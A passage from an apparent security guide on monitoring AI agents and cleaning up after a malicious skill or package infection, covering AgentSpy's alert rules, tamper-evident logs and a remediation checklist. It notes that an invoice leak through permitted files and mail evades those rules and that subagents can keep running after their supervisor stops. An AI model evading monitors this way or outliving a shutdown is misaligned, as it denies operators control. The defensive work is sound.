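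Harness logs don't cover what an orchestrator program does directly, so the operating system has to record that. *AgentSpy* (2026) monitors an agent while it uses a skill and raises alerts for four kinds of event: reading credentials; changing files outside the workspace; running programs from untrusted places or gaining privileges; and contacting untrusted domains. An operator could use the same four rules to decide which events to examine first. These rules would miss the invoice leak, which uses permitted files and the firm's own mail service.

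The logs also have to be kept where the orchestrator can't alter them, on another machine or in an append-only store. Muruaga's gateway does not act if it cannot write to its log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing or removing an entry breaks the chain, although someone could still delete the latest entries undetected unless the latest hash is also stored elsewhere. RuntimeTickets marks each condition as met, broken or unknown, and in 8,400 checks of altered or incomplete logs it never wrongly reported a condition as met. Detailed logs can contain passwords and customer data, so they need protection too.

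### Cleaning up after an infection

Uninstalling the package is not enough, because stolen keys and planted files remain. The order of the work matters:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network and stop every agent on it, including agents running elsewhere on its behalf. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that subagents can continue unnoticed after somebody stops their supervisor. Keep a copy of the disk and logs for the investigation.
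2. Check for a destructive trigger, like the one in the keyv worm, before cancelling any credentials. Shutting the machine down also prevents a trigger on it from running.
3. Replace credentials from a clean machine, since malware on the infected one could steal the new ones. The list includes SSH keys, cloud and model provider keys, GitHub and npm tokens, browser passwords and logged-in sessions. Move cryptocurrency to a new wallet, because nobody can change the key of an old one.
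4. Look for access the attacker created with the stolen keys. On npm this means unfamiliar tokens, maintainers and releases, and on GitHub new access keys and commits.
5. Remove planted configuration, or erase the machine and reinstall it from a trusted source. Reinstalling is safer after an infostealer or a worm, because an operator can rarely be sure of having found every file.
6. Check shared repositories, and warn colleagues who downloaded them.

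The files that Claude Code's sandbox protects from shell commands make a good checklist for step 5. In the project, they include the `.claude` folder's settings, skills, agents, commands, hooks, workflows and scheduled tasks, as well as `.mcp.json`, shell startup files, editor settings and Git hooks. In the home directory, they include `~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json`. Operators should add the equivalent files for any other harnesses they use, programs that start at login, the Git template folder, Python's `.pth` files and any lockfile that still names the package.

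Restoring a backup made after the installation can also bring back malicious files. The logs should show when the package first ran. An operator who cannot establish that date should restore only documents and reviewed source code.
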